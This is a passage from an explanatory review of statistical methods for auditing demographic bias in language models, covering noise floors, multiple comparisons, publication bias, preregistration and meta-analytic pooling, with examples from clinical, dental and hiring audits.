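Young and Matthews designed their November 2026 audit to separate bias from these kinds of noise. In their first study, four open-weight models assessed six cases of acute pain. The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. It added 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier audit, though some configurations received only the original six. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, identified by an explicit label or by a name. The researchers compared every other group with White men on the same case.

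Young and Matthews used at least two names per group, which prevented a likely error. When names identified the patients, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. But the average difference was 0.133 points on a ten-point scale when the White man was called Greg Baker, and only 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the model would have appeared to favour all the other groups. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they treat the name's effect as a hypothesis.

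They also repeated each prompt with different seeds (random starting points) to measure the noise floor, or how often an answer changes when the prompt stays the same. The table shows how often the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed in the first study, when the prompt stated race and sex.

| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different group, new seed | Different group, same seed |
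|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

19% of Gemma's decisions changed when the patient's race or sex changed, but almost as many changed when the patient stayed the same. An auditor who didn't measure this noise floor might attribute the full 19% to race or sex. Comparing patients on the same seed removed much of the noise for three of the models. This method was less reliable in the second study, where half of the 22 configurations that accepted seeds showed no benefit.

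The noise floor is not the smallest bias that an audit can find. Random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out, so with enough cases an audit can detect an average gap of 2 points even if 18% of answers change at random. The relevant limit is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that an audit would have a good chance of finding:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × standard error

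The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, which is added to give an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. In the example with ten vignettes, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points using the clustered standard error, whereas the naive standard error would give only 5.

Young and Matthews' first study had the same weakness. They calculated minimum detectable effects of 4 to 14 percentage points for opioid decisions by counting every pair of answers. When they used the six cases as the unit of analysis, the confidence intervals extended as far as 25 points. With only six cases, the smallest p-value their test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, which was too large to remain significant after correction for comparing seven groups with White men. The second study therefore used the case as the unit throughout and relied mainly on the 50 clinician-written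 cases. These cases were harder to obtain than model answers, for which the paid services charged less than $15 in total.

Neither study found a difference that remained statistically significant after its main correction for multiple comparisons. In the second study, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had p-values below 0.05 before correction, but none were significant afterwards. A less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration and outcome, left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients.

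The evidence of equal treatment is strongest for pain ratings. On the 50 cases, equivalence tests ruled out differences of a quarter of a point or more in 237 of 238 comparisons. For opioid offers, they ruled out differences of 10 percentage points or more in 229 of 238 comparisons, but differences of 5 points or more in only 170. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered opioids to at least 95% of White men, so no other group could have received them much more often.

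Even the analysis was hard to repeat at first. The researchers calculated p-values by randomly reversing the signs of the differences 10,000 times, and one corrected p-value changed from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs with no change in its data. They switched to 200,000 reversals and gave each comparison its own random seed. Anyone can now rerun the analysis from the saved answers and get the same figures. But all the answers came from short, structured prompts, so a test with longer medical notes could reach a different conclusion.

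## Are the published results a fair sample of what was found?

A meta-analysis can combine only the results that researchers report. If they choose which results to report based on what the results show, the pooled estimate will be wrong even if they did every audit carefully.

The earlier example of thirty audits shows how far selective publication can distort a pooled estimate. The true gap was 2 points in favour of group A, but an audit had to measure a gap of at least 3.9 points for it to be statistically significant, and only about five would do so. If researchers published only those five, the published gaps would average about 5 points. Pooling them would give a 95% confidence interval from about 3.2 to 6.7 points, which excludes the true gap.

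### How results go missing

The best-known reason published results may not be a fair sample is the file drawer problem, in which researchers don't write up null results or journals reject them. Most of the evidence comes from other fields. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues that linked selective reporting to unpublished null results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the repetitions found effects about half as large.

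A researcher can also keep changing the analysis until it gives a significant result, which is known as p-hacking. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch, 2025) describes a version in which the researcher adjusts the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) also covers the choice of model and settings when models are used to label text. It points out that researchers may not know about some of these choices, because the software makes them by default.

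Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter in measuring anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Bias auditors have the same choices to make, although anchoring is not a bias against a social group.

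Auditors can also choose among groups and measures. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone could make an unfair algorithm look fair by reporting only the groups that show no difference, or by switching to a more flattering measure. In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), a case study of predicting public health insurance coverage, different ways of evaluating the same model gave very different fairness scores. Neither paper is about chatbots.

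Finally, a paper can report everything and still stress the most striking part. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on descriptions of patients with possible anorexia. The abstract states that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression, but this is based on an odds ratio of 6.09. If 20% of White patients received the diagnosis, that odds ratio would mean about 60% of Black patients did, or three times as many. This is still a very large difference, but a reader of the abstract would think it was twice as large.

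Emphasis can also play down an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran lead with their finding that none of their 36 comparisons remained significant after correction. They acknowledge that a reader could instead see a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in the ratings, which appeared in four of the five models.

### The arithmetic of many comparisons

When there is no true effect, a single test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one does is:

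1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 = 64%

An audit reaches 20 comparisons easily, for example by comparing five groups with a reference group on four outcomes.

| Independent comparisons | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 36 | 84% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |

Comparisons within an audit are rarely independent, because they usually share a reference group. If a model happens to rate the White men in the sample low, every other group will appear to be favoured. The chance of getting any false positives is therefore somewhat lower than in the table, but when they occur, they tend to occur several at a time.

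The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls back to about 5%. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study of pain treatment, and none was significant after correction. An auditor who made as many but reported only those with p-values below 0.05 could publish many apparent biases, and readers could not apply the correction without knowing the total number of comparisons.

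### What is known about bias audits in particular

There is good evidence that an auditor's choices can change the verdict. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit methods to ten models. On age, a hiring test that forced the model to choose favoured younger candidates, while another forced-choice test leaned towards older people. Age was also the only kind of bias for which the methods agreed on the ranking of models more than chance would explain (p = 0.012), but this agreement was no longer significant under the exclusion rule that the study used elsewhere. The paper reports both results, but a less careful auditor could have reported only the significant one.

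How often auditors exploit such choices is another matter. There seems to be no published figure for the share of bias audits that fixed their plans in advance, and no statistical test for selective publication among them. The closest evidence comes from neighbouring fields:

- *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers that used language models. Only 46.5% mentioned refining their prompts. Some of the others may have used the first prompt they wrote, but probably not all.
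- *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) checked whether noisy results exaggerated the benefits of certain model designs. The corrected effects were small, but each rested on only about six tasks, and none concerned fairness.
- *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for making models more efficient, compared how often preprints and papers with a named journal or conference reported an improvement. The same comparison would be possible for bias audits.

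It is reasonable to suspect that bias audits are selectively reported, but nobody has measured this. Reviews that include only journal articles are the most exposed. Omar and colleagues counted bias in 22 of 24 studies, all of them peer-reviewed, so if journals prefer positive findings, that would have raised the count. Such counts can influence later research. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found racial or ethnic bias in over 90% of the studies that tested for it, and take this as confirmation that bias is pervasive. The figure matches the count of 10 out of 11 by Omar and colleagues, whose own descriptions of the studies do not support it.

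### Incentives in both directions

An academic who finds that a popular chatbot discriminates has a more newsworthy result than one who finds no discrimination. As more papers report bias, though, a well-designed study that finds none becomes more surprising and easier to publish. Many audits also appear as preprints, so an author with a null result does not need a journal's approval to make it public.

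Developers have the opposite incentive, since they profit from models that look fair. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten reports in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic tested their own models. In 17 of the reports' 23 evaluations of social bias, the developers assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke biased answers or started from openly harmful material. In one example, a user asks for jokes about a Muslim man in a wheelchair, and the model should refuse. The developers did little testing of ordinary requests, such as writing a résumé for someone called Keisha, where other researchers had found bias.

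A developer could therefore publish every result without having run the most important tests. But the review does not show that any company hid unfavourable results, and it covers one evaluation that published them. Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, reported that the company's model discriminated by age, race and gender.

### When a significant result is a small one

In a very large audit, almost any difference is statistically significant, so an auditor who wants to report bias hardly needs to select results. Saravi and colleagues sent 705 dental X-rays to three models, in 12 versions each, and collected 25,380 recommendations. Ten versions stated the patient's race or ethnicity and sex, and two did not. Everything else about the patient stayed the same. Among other things, the models scored from 1 to 5 how invasive the treatment should be and how poor the prognosis was.

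All three models gave significantly different recommendations for some groups. The table shows some of the differences from White patients.

| Model | Outcome and group | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worse prognosis, Black patients | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.4 | More invasive treatment, Hispanic patients | 0.052 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | More invasive treatment, Black patients | 0.026 | 0.007 |
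| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More invasive treatment, Black patients | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Each difference is at least about four standard errors from zero but less than 6% of the distance between one category and the next. Saravi and colleagues warn that trivially small effects can be statistically significant in a sample this large. With 70 X-rays instead of 705, the standard error of the last result would have been about 0.013, and a difference of 0.016 would not have been significant.

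The number of comparisons does not explain these results. The team required p-values below 0.01 to allow for five main outcomes. But it also tested three models and compared four groups with White patients, which makes up to 60 comparisons by race. Correcting for all 60 would lower the threshold to about 0.0008, and most of the significant results would still meet it.

It is harder to judge whether the differences matter. An average of 0.055 could mean that Claude gave 55 in every 1,000 Black patients a prognosis one full category worse, which would matter to those patients. The study could not check which recommendations were right. Other influences were clearly larger. Claude diagnosed an impacted tooth in 2.6% of the X-rays, while the other two models did so in more than 83%. GPT-5.4's stated confidence changed for 369 of the 705 X-rays (52%) when the researchers deleted two fields marked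 "Not stated", and in 46% of cases when they filled those fields in with a race and a sex.

### Looking for missing studies

Meta-analysts have several methods for detecting selective publication, but all of them need effect sizes. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* notes that these methods therefore cannot make a vote count reliable.

A **funnel plot** is a chart with each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom, so a complete set of results should look like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null results are missing, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

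**Egger's test** checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a line:

effect = a + b × standard error

If b differs significantly from zero, the funnel is lopsided. Suppose three audits have standard errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 points and report gaps of 1, 2 and 4 points. Each gap is just large enough to be significant. The line through them has b = 2 and a = 0, so the predicted gap for a perfectly precise audit is zero. With real data, this pattern would suggest that less precise audits were published only when chance had exaggerated their results.

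**Trim-and-fill** removes the most extreme small studies until the funnel is symmetrical and recalculates its centre. It then restores those studies and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side.

**Selection models** estimate how a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value. If only one in five non-significant audits were published, for example, ten published ones would represent fifty conducted, so the model would give them more weight.

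Methods for detecting publication bias often fail even in medicine, where they are common. Afonso, Ramirez-Campillo and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Misinterpreting and Misusing “Publication Bias” in Meta-analyses*, describe an experiment in which 41 medical researchers judged only 52.5% of funnel plots correctly, with ten studies in each plot. According to *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, Egger's test has less than a 50% chance of detecting publication bias unless the bias is extreme or there are many studies, for example more than 50.

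### Why these methods suit audits badly

Selective publication is harder to detect in bias audits than in drug trials, partly because Egger's test and trim-and-fill look for studies missing from one side of a funnel plot. A drug trial is usually more publishable if the drug works, but an audit may be publishable whichever group the model favours. If researchers published significant gaps in both directions and left out everything in between, the funnel plot would be hollow but symmetrical, and Egger's test would not detect the missing studies. The average gap could still be about right, but tau, the estimated spread of the true gaps, would be too large.

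The methods also assume that a small standard error marks a large and careful study. Medical researchers have to recruit more patients to make an estimate more precise, but auditors can simply send more prompts. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, report an audit with 1.9 billion data points. McCalla and colleagues collected 11,520 diagnoses, but half came from clear-cut cases that nearly always received the same diagnosis. The other half came from just three versions of an ambiguous case, combined with 192 patient descriptions and ten model configurations. Their odds ratio of 6.09 has a narrow 95% confidence interval (5.13 to 7.24), which would put the audit near the top of a funnel plot, although we can infer little from it about patients with other symptoms.

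In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) simulated studies whose reported standard errors were misleadingly small. These errors made both funnel-based corrections and selection models less reliable, and a simple unweighted average sometimes did better. They propose replacing each study's reported precision with the precision predicted from its sample size, reasoning that collecting more data is harder than adjusting a standard error. In an audit, the number of prompts is the easiest thing to increase, so an analyst would have to use the number of distinct cases as the sample size. Even that number may not reflect effort, because language models can write the cases too, as they did for the first drafts of McCalla and colleagues' descriptions.

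*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that a lopsided funnel plot is not proof of publication bias, since small studies may differ from large ones in other ways. Suppose small audits use long cases written by doctors, large ones use short cases written by a model, and bias is greater in the long cases. The funnel plot would then be lopsided even if every audit had been published.

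*Efficacy of Ultrasound-Guided Pectointercostal Fascial Block Versus Control and Alternative Regional Techniques* pooled 13 trials of a nerve block for heart surgery. Their results were about as heterogeneous (I-squared 97.7%) as the hiring results for 14 models that Gao and colleagues published. One version of trim-and-fill added no studies, while another added six and left no clear effect. The review concluded that the funnel plot's asymmetry was at least as likely to come from real differences between the trials as from selective publication.

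Egger's test is no more helpful for Gao and colleagues' results. Treating each model as a study gives b = −3.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +12. If the models' gaps were all in the same direction and each just large enough to be significant, b would be about 2 or −2. The interval includes both values and zero, so the test cannot distinguish heavy selection from none.

Newer methods have similar limits. *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) tests a way to fill in outcomes that studies measured but did not report. The method's estimates became unstable in simulations with only six studies, high heterogeneity and strong selection.

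### Published nulls and plans made in advance

Some auditors do publish null results. Young and Matthews expected models to give patients with non-White names lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids, but found no such pattern. They also cite an earlier study by another team, which tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases and found that race and sex did not affect pain ratings or opioid recommendations. The meta-analysis of persuasion by Hölbling and colleagues also reported no consistent difference between models and humans. We can't tell from these examples how many null results went unpublished.

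Preregistration offers better protection because researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data, so readers can tell a planned test from one chosen afterwards. Vaccaro cites evidence from the social sciences that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies.

A public, dated plan is better evidence than a statement that a plan existed. Saravi and colleagues say they specified their hypotheses and calculated the necessary sample size in advance. But the calculation uses a correlation between answers that they say they observed only later. This probably did no harm, because the number of X-rays was fixed anyway.

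Young and Matthews did not preregister their study and describe their analyses as exploratory. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and kept later additions separate from the planned comparisons.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying one version after another. Critics quoted by Vaccaro see little benefit in preregistering such experiments, and a dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, though this works only if they answer truthfully.

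Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter rule. Researchers would register an experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they could not tune the prompt to that model. They tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (assumed to be none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (about half the time). They tried 11 configurations on 20 models. In about 73% of the cases where a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear in the next model.

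That figure may overstate how well the method works. In the calorie task, a model showed a false effect if it chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so some of the false effects were probably due to chance and would have been unlikely to recur anyway. The rule also suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one particular model, which an employer may need. If a gap disappears in the next model, the first result may have been false, or the two models may really differ.

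Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, have preregistered a test of whether models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike. They know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that published its hypotheses before running any models. Their plan lists four hypotheses, the statistical tests for each, and the questions whose answers they will not treat as confirmed, whatever the data show. It also gives the smallest effect each part could detect. One part uses 50 pairs of requests to compare how often models refuse the same request about different groups. If a model refused exactly one of the two requests in 15 of those pairs, the test could reliably detect a difference only if those refusals were split between the groups by about 84% to 16% or more unevenly.

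The researchers have not yet tested a model, but a review of their first 58 test items found faults in 24 of the 25 groups of related items. Some prompts gave away what the researchers were looking for, and some pairs were not properly matched. Because no model had answered the items, the researchers could correct them without knowing which corrections would make a model look more biased.

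## Which statistical methods could combine the audits, and is rerunning them better?

Even if researchers published every audit they ran, the results would be hard to pool because they are not independent. An audit that tests ten models with five prompts produces fifty gaps, all based on the same names and cases. The random-effects formulas used earlier would treat these as fifty independent studies and make the pooled estimate look far too precise. Other methods avoid this mistake but need more data, and one needs every answer the models gave.

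### Many results from one audit

A multilevel meta-analysis divides heterogeneity among its sources. For the gap that study i found in AI model j with prompt k, it assumes:

gap = μ + s_i + m_j + p_k + random error

Here, μ is the average gap, and s_i is the effect of the materials that study i used throughout, such as its names and cases. Similarly, m_j is the effect of the AI model, and p_k is the effect of the prompt. Each kind of effect varies around zero with its own standard deviation (τ_s, τ_m or τ_p), which the analyst estimates from the data.

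Unlike a prompt, which usually belongs to one study, an AI model can appear in many. At least five of the eight audits that Lukk lists tested GPT-3.5. If those audits used the same version, the analysis should give it the same m_j in each.

Suppose the three standard deviations are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 percentage points. Audit A tests four models with the same ten prompts, and audit B tests a different model with one prompt. Ignoring random error, the audits would get these weights:

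| | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 40 | 1 |
| Variance of the audit's average | 1.0² + 1.5²/4 + 2.0²/10 ≈ 1.96 | 1.0² + 1.5² + 2.0² = 7.25 |
| Weight in a multilevel analysis | 79% | 21% |
| Weight if every result counts as a study | 98% | 2% |

Audit A still counts for more, but not forty times more. The same figures imply that if we used the average to predict the true gap in a new audit of one new model with one new prompt, the prediction would typically be off by √7.25 ≈ 2.7 points. The prompt accounts for the largest part of that error.

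Estimating three spreads at once takes at least about ten studies, most of them with several models and prompts, because a study with only one prompt cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the study. Ecologists face similar problems with repeated measurements, and *An assessment of statistical methods for non-independent data in ecological meta-analyses* (Song, Peacor and colleagues, 2022) discusses multilevel models as one solution.

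Auditors could also use multilevel analysis within a single large study. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) crossed 11 models with a set of scenarios and languages. It analysed the results separately for each combination, for each scenario averaged over the models, and for each category of bias. A multilevel analysis would combine these steps and also estimate how much the bias varies between models, which averaging over the models doesn't show.

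### When nobody knows how the results are related

A multilevel analysis can give the wrong standard error if it leaves out a source of dependence, such as two teams using the same list of names. Robust variance estimation needs fewer assumptions. The analyst calculates an average with any reasonable weights, then estimates its standard error from how far each study as a whole lies from that average.

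Suppose four audits report three gaps each: 5, 4 and 3 points; 0, −1 and −2; 3, 2 and 1; and 0, −1 and −2. The average is 1. Treating the 12 gaps as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. The robust method first adds up each audit's deviations from the average, which come to 9, −6, 3 and −6:

robust standard error = √(9² + 6² + 3² + 6²) / 12 ≈ 1.1

A correction for having only four audits raises this to 1.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +4.9 points.

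The method works best with many studies. The minimum of about 50 clusters mentioned earlier applies here too, although small-sample corrections make the method usable with fewer. The method also assumes that clusters are independent, but audits that test the same AI model are not. Putting all the audits that tested GPT-3.5 into one cluster would reduce Lukk's eight audits to at most four clusters.

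### Explaining the differences

Meta-regression can test the effects of several features at once, not just format. For bias audits on a common scale, the equation might look like this:

gap = b₀ + b₁ × ranking + b₂ × release year + b₃ × explicit label + study and model effects + random error

"Ranking" is 1 if the AI model ranked applicants and 0 if it rated them. "Explicit label" is 1 if the prompt stated the applicant's group and 0 if only a name signalled it. The coefficient b₁ is the difference between ranking and rating when the AI models are the same age and the prompts signal the group in the same way.

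A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies for each feature, so this equation would need about thirty. Eight audits are far too few. Even thirty would not be enough if format and model always changed together, as in this invented example:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Average gap of +2 points | No audits |
| Ranking | No audits | Average gap of −1 point |

The 3-point difference could come entirely from the format or entirely from the model. The two could also have opposite effects, with ranking raising the gap by 1 point and the newer model lowering it by 4. More audits of the same two kinds would make the estimate of the difference more precise but wouldn't show what caused it. If one team had the newer model rate applicants and found a gap of +1.5, an analyst could attribute 0.5 points to the model and 2.5 to the format, assuming that the format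 affects both models equally. Checking that assumption would require an audit in which the older model ranks applicants.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, shows why it helps to test the same models in several formats. Twenty-two models chose between pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then saw each pair again with the names swapped. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When the same models rated CVs one at a time, women's average scores were only negligibly higher. Differences between models cannot explain the contrast, because all 22 did both tasks. If one team had published only the choices, and another had published only ratings from different models, a reviewer could not have ruled out that explanation.

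### Pooling the raw responses

If auditors share every answer, an analyst can fit one model to all of them. For yes-or-no decisions, a suitable equation is:

log odds of a yes = case + prompt + AI model + (b + d_j) × group

The coefficient b is the average effect of belonging to a group, and d_j is how much the effect for AI model j differs from that average. The analyst can add terms for format and study, and define groups and outcomes the same way for all the audits. A reviewer who has only summaries must use each team's definitions.

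An analyst with the raw answers from two audits, a million from each, still has only two sets of names and cases. But if each audit used both formats, even a few audits could give good evidence about the effect of format, because the analyst could compare formats within each one.

Opposite biases can cancel out in the average effect b. For this reason, *PowerBench* (2026), which measures when 24 models refuse requests that would shift power, calculates each model's bias both with and without its sign. It also pools three types of request, which gives 576 prompts compared with 192 in the control condition. *PowerBench* acknowledges that an effect of the same size could therefore be significant in the pooled data but not in the control.

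A reviewer with access to the answers can also redo the original tests. Rozado's main significance test compares the 56.9% of choices that went to women with the 43.1% that went to men as if they were separate samples, and reports a z-score of 33.99. But both percentages come from the same set of choices, so the test should compare 56.9% with 50%. That gives a z-score of about 24, which is still far above the significance threshold. For a single model close to the threshold, the correction could change whether the result is significant.

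### Why pooling worked for human employers

Researchers have pooled correspondence experiments on human employers for years. Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, combined 28 US experiments with 55,842 applications for 26,326 positions. In the 24 studies since 1989, White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos. Discrimination against African Americans had not changed over 25 years. Adjusting for applicants' education and gender, the study method, the occupation and the local labour market hardly changed the result.

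A later experiment, *Do black lives matter to employers?*, closely matched the meta-analysis's average. Before the killing of George Floyd, employers in Boston and Philadelphia responded to 24.5% of White applicants and 17.9% of Black applicants, a ratio of 1.37, compared with 1.36 in the meta-analysis. A match this close is partly luck, but the pooled estimate did describe a new study of the same kind.

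Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, covered many more kinds of discrimination. They collected 306 experiments from 169 studies published between 2005 and 2020, with over 900,000 applications in total. For each experiment they calculated a ratio:

discrimination ratio = minority callback rate / majority callback rate

A ratio of 0.75 means that minority applicants received 25% fewer positive responses. Calculating it requires the number of applications and callbacks for each group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback rates were 6.45% and 9.65%, which gives a ratio of about 0.67. These figures were missing for 32 experiments. The team wrote to the researchers and obtained the figures for 12, but had to leave out the other 20.

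| Reason for discrimination | Pooled ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Age | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Physical appearance | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| Race or national origin | 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Marital status | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.97 |

Pooling was possible because the experiments shared a design and counted the same kind of outcome, a positive response from an employer. They also sampled many decision makers. Researchers who answer a thousand job advertisements may test hundreds of employers, so their result is already an average over those employers, whereas a thousand prompts to GPT-4o test a single decision maker.

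The results varied despite the shared design. I-squared ranged from 82% to 99% for the larger categories, and most of the prediction intervals were very wide. Some of the variation reflected differences between groups. Arab applicants received about 46% fewer positive responses and Black applicants 36% fewer. Hispanic applicants received 13% fewer, which was not significant, but the gap rose to 18% and became significant when the team removed one outlier. Revisions to the review may also have changed its results, since the figure for race was 34% in 2021 but 29% in the version that Lippens later cited.

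Some variation also comes from the jobs themselves. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 US job advertisements. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's in management but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative work. Even when studies measure the same outcome, it may not be the most important one. Most field experiments measure only callbacks, but *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018) found more discrimination in job offers than in callbacks.

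### Is the average meaningful?

In *Meaningless Means* (2022), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argue that many meta-analytic averages have no useful meaning. For example, walking can bring people closer to the kitchen, burn calories or send them off a cliff. A researcher could convert all three effects to standard deviations and average them, but nobody would learn anything from "the average effect of walking". Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson criticize meta-analyses of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, for the same reason. The average also depends on which studies researchers happened to run, so a literature with mostly strong interventions will show a large average effect.

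They also object that an average of valid and invalid studies is invalid, since design flaws do not cancel out as random errors do. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) gives an example from a meta-analysis of nudges by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. The three largest effects came from one Swedish supermarket study of organic bananas, which compared its shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales instead of using a randomly assigned control group. Removing that study lowered the average effect from 8.7 to 6.4 percentage points.

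DellaVigna and Linos called the criticisms "largely fair". They checked 15 more papers, which covered the remaining effects above the median, and judged 14 to be valid experiments. They also defended meta-analyses of narrow topics with similar interventions and outcomes. Simonsohn and his co-authors agree that pooling may be informative when studies have identical manipulations and measures. Both sides could therefore accept a meta-analysis of yes-or-no hiring decisions about otherwise identical applicants, but would have reason to reject an average of hiring decisions and word associations.

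The disagreement is sharper over what to do with mixed literatures. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maximilian Maier and his co-authors defend their own analysis of nudges. They agree that best practice would not pool such different nudges, but argue that doing so can improve estimates of individual effects through shrinkage, which moves an uncertain result towards the average:

adjusted result = average + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (result − average)

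In one study, with only 20 participants, sleep reminders had an apparent effect of 1.18 standard deviations. Shrinkage reduced it to 0.07.

Shrinkage would change the results of small bias audits most. In the earlier meta-analysis of 14 hiring models, the average gap was −0.57 points and τ² was 0.85. If an audit with a standard error of 2 points found a gap of +5, shrinkage would reduce it to about +0.4. Llama-3.1-8B's gap, which had a standard error of only 0.25, would change only from −3.0 to −2.8. But how well shrinkage works depends on which studies are combined. Moving a hospital triage result towards an average from hiring would improve it only if hiring results are informative about triage, which the critics doubt.

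Maier and his co-authors also use pooling to measure heterogeneity. They estimate that 21.5% of academic nudges have effects above 0.3 standard deviations, even though their paper's title includes the phrase "no evidence for nudging". They now say they would add the word "overall". Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) is harsher, calling an average meaningless on its own when the same analysis finds considerable heterogeneity.

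Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, raise a more technical objection. They describe a study by its setting, how it measures the outcome and the two conditions it compares. Studies are "harmonized" if they share a design, meaning that they measure the outcome the same way and compare the same conditions. Unless two studies are harmonized, a difference between the effects they find could be due to their settings, their designs or both.

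In a bias audit, the AI model is part of the setting, while the format and the signal of group membership are part of the design. Suppose the true gap is 2 points when models rate applicants and 0 when they rank them. A review of eight rating audits and two ranking audits would average 1.6, while a review of two rating audits and eight ranking audits would average 0.4. Adding audits in the same proportions would only make each average more precise. Slough and Tyson warn that adding studies reduces random error but increases the influence of differences in design.

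Slough and Tyson show that audits need harmonized designs even if a reviewer asks only whether they agree on direction. If a model favours a group in ratings but not in rankings, as Lukk found for Asian claimants, an accurate audit that uses ratings will disagree with an accurate audit that uses rankings.

Slough and Tyson's argument is strongest when a change in design has a large effect, and researchers can measure how large it is. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the gap between Black and White applicants was almost the same in ratings and rankings, so pooling the two formats would probably do little harm to that comparison. Slough and Tyson recommend a sequence of replications that measures how much each design change matters. That would take years with human employers, but language models are much easier to retest.

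### Running one large experiment instead

In a crossed experiment, every model receives every combination of case, prompt and signal. Testing 20 models with 10 prompts, 3 sets of names, 100 cases and 2 groups would take 120,000 answers, less than a fifth as many as Gao and colleagues collected. The analyst could then estimate the effect of each feature separately, without guessing whether a difference between two old papers came from the model or the prompt. Covering a wide range of prompts matters more than exactly how they are chosen. In simulated audits by Gan and colleagues, spreading 200 responses evenly across types of prompt gave an average error of 1.75 points, only slightly less than the 1.86 points from choosing prompts at random.

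Elbouanani and colleagues ran such an experiment in their audit of 1.9 billion data points. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences that already determined the right answer. For example, one sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims collapsed under scrutiny, so the right label is "not credible" whether the plan is Sweden's or Algeria's. They tested 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries on four tasks each, with about 1,000 sentences per task. They repeated all of these tests for 192 combinations of model, language and prompt, using 16 models, three languages and four prompts.

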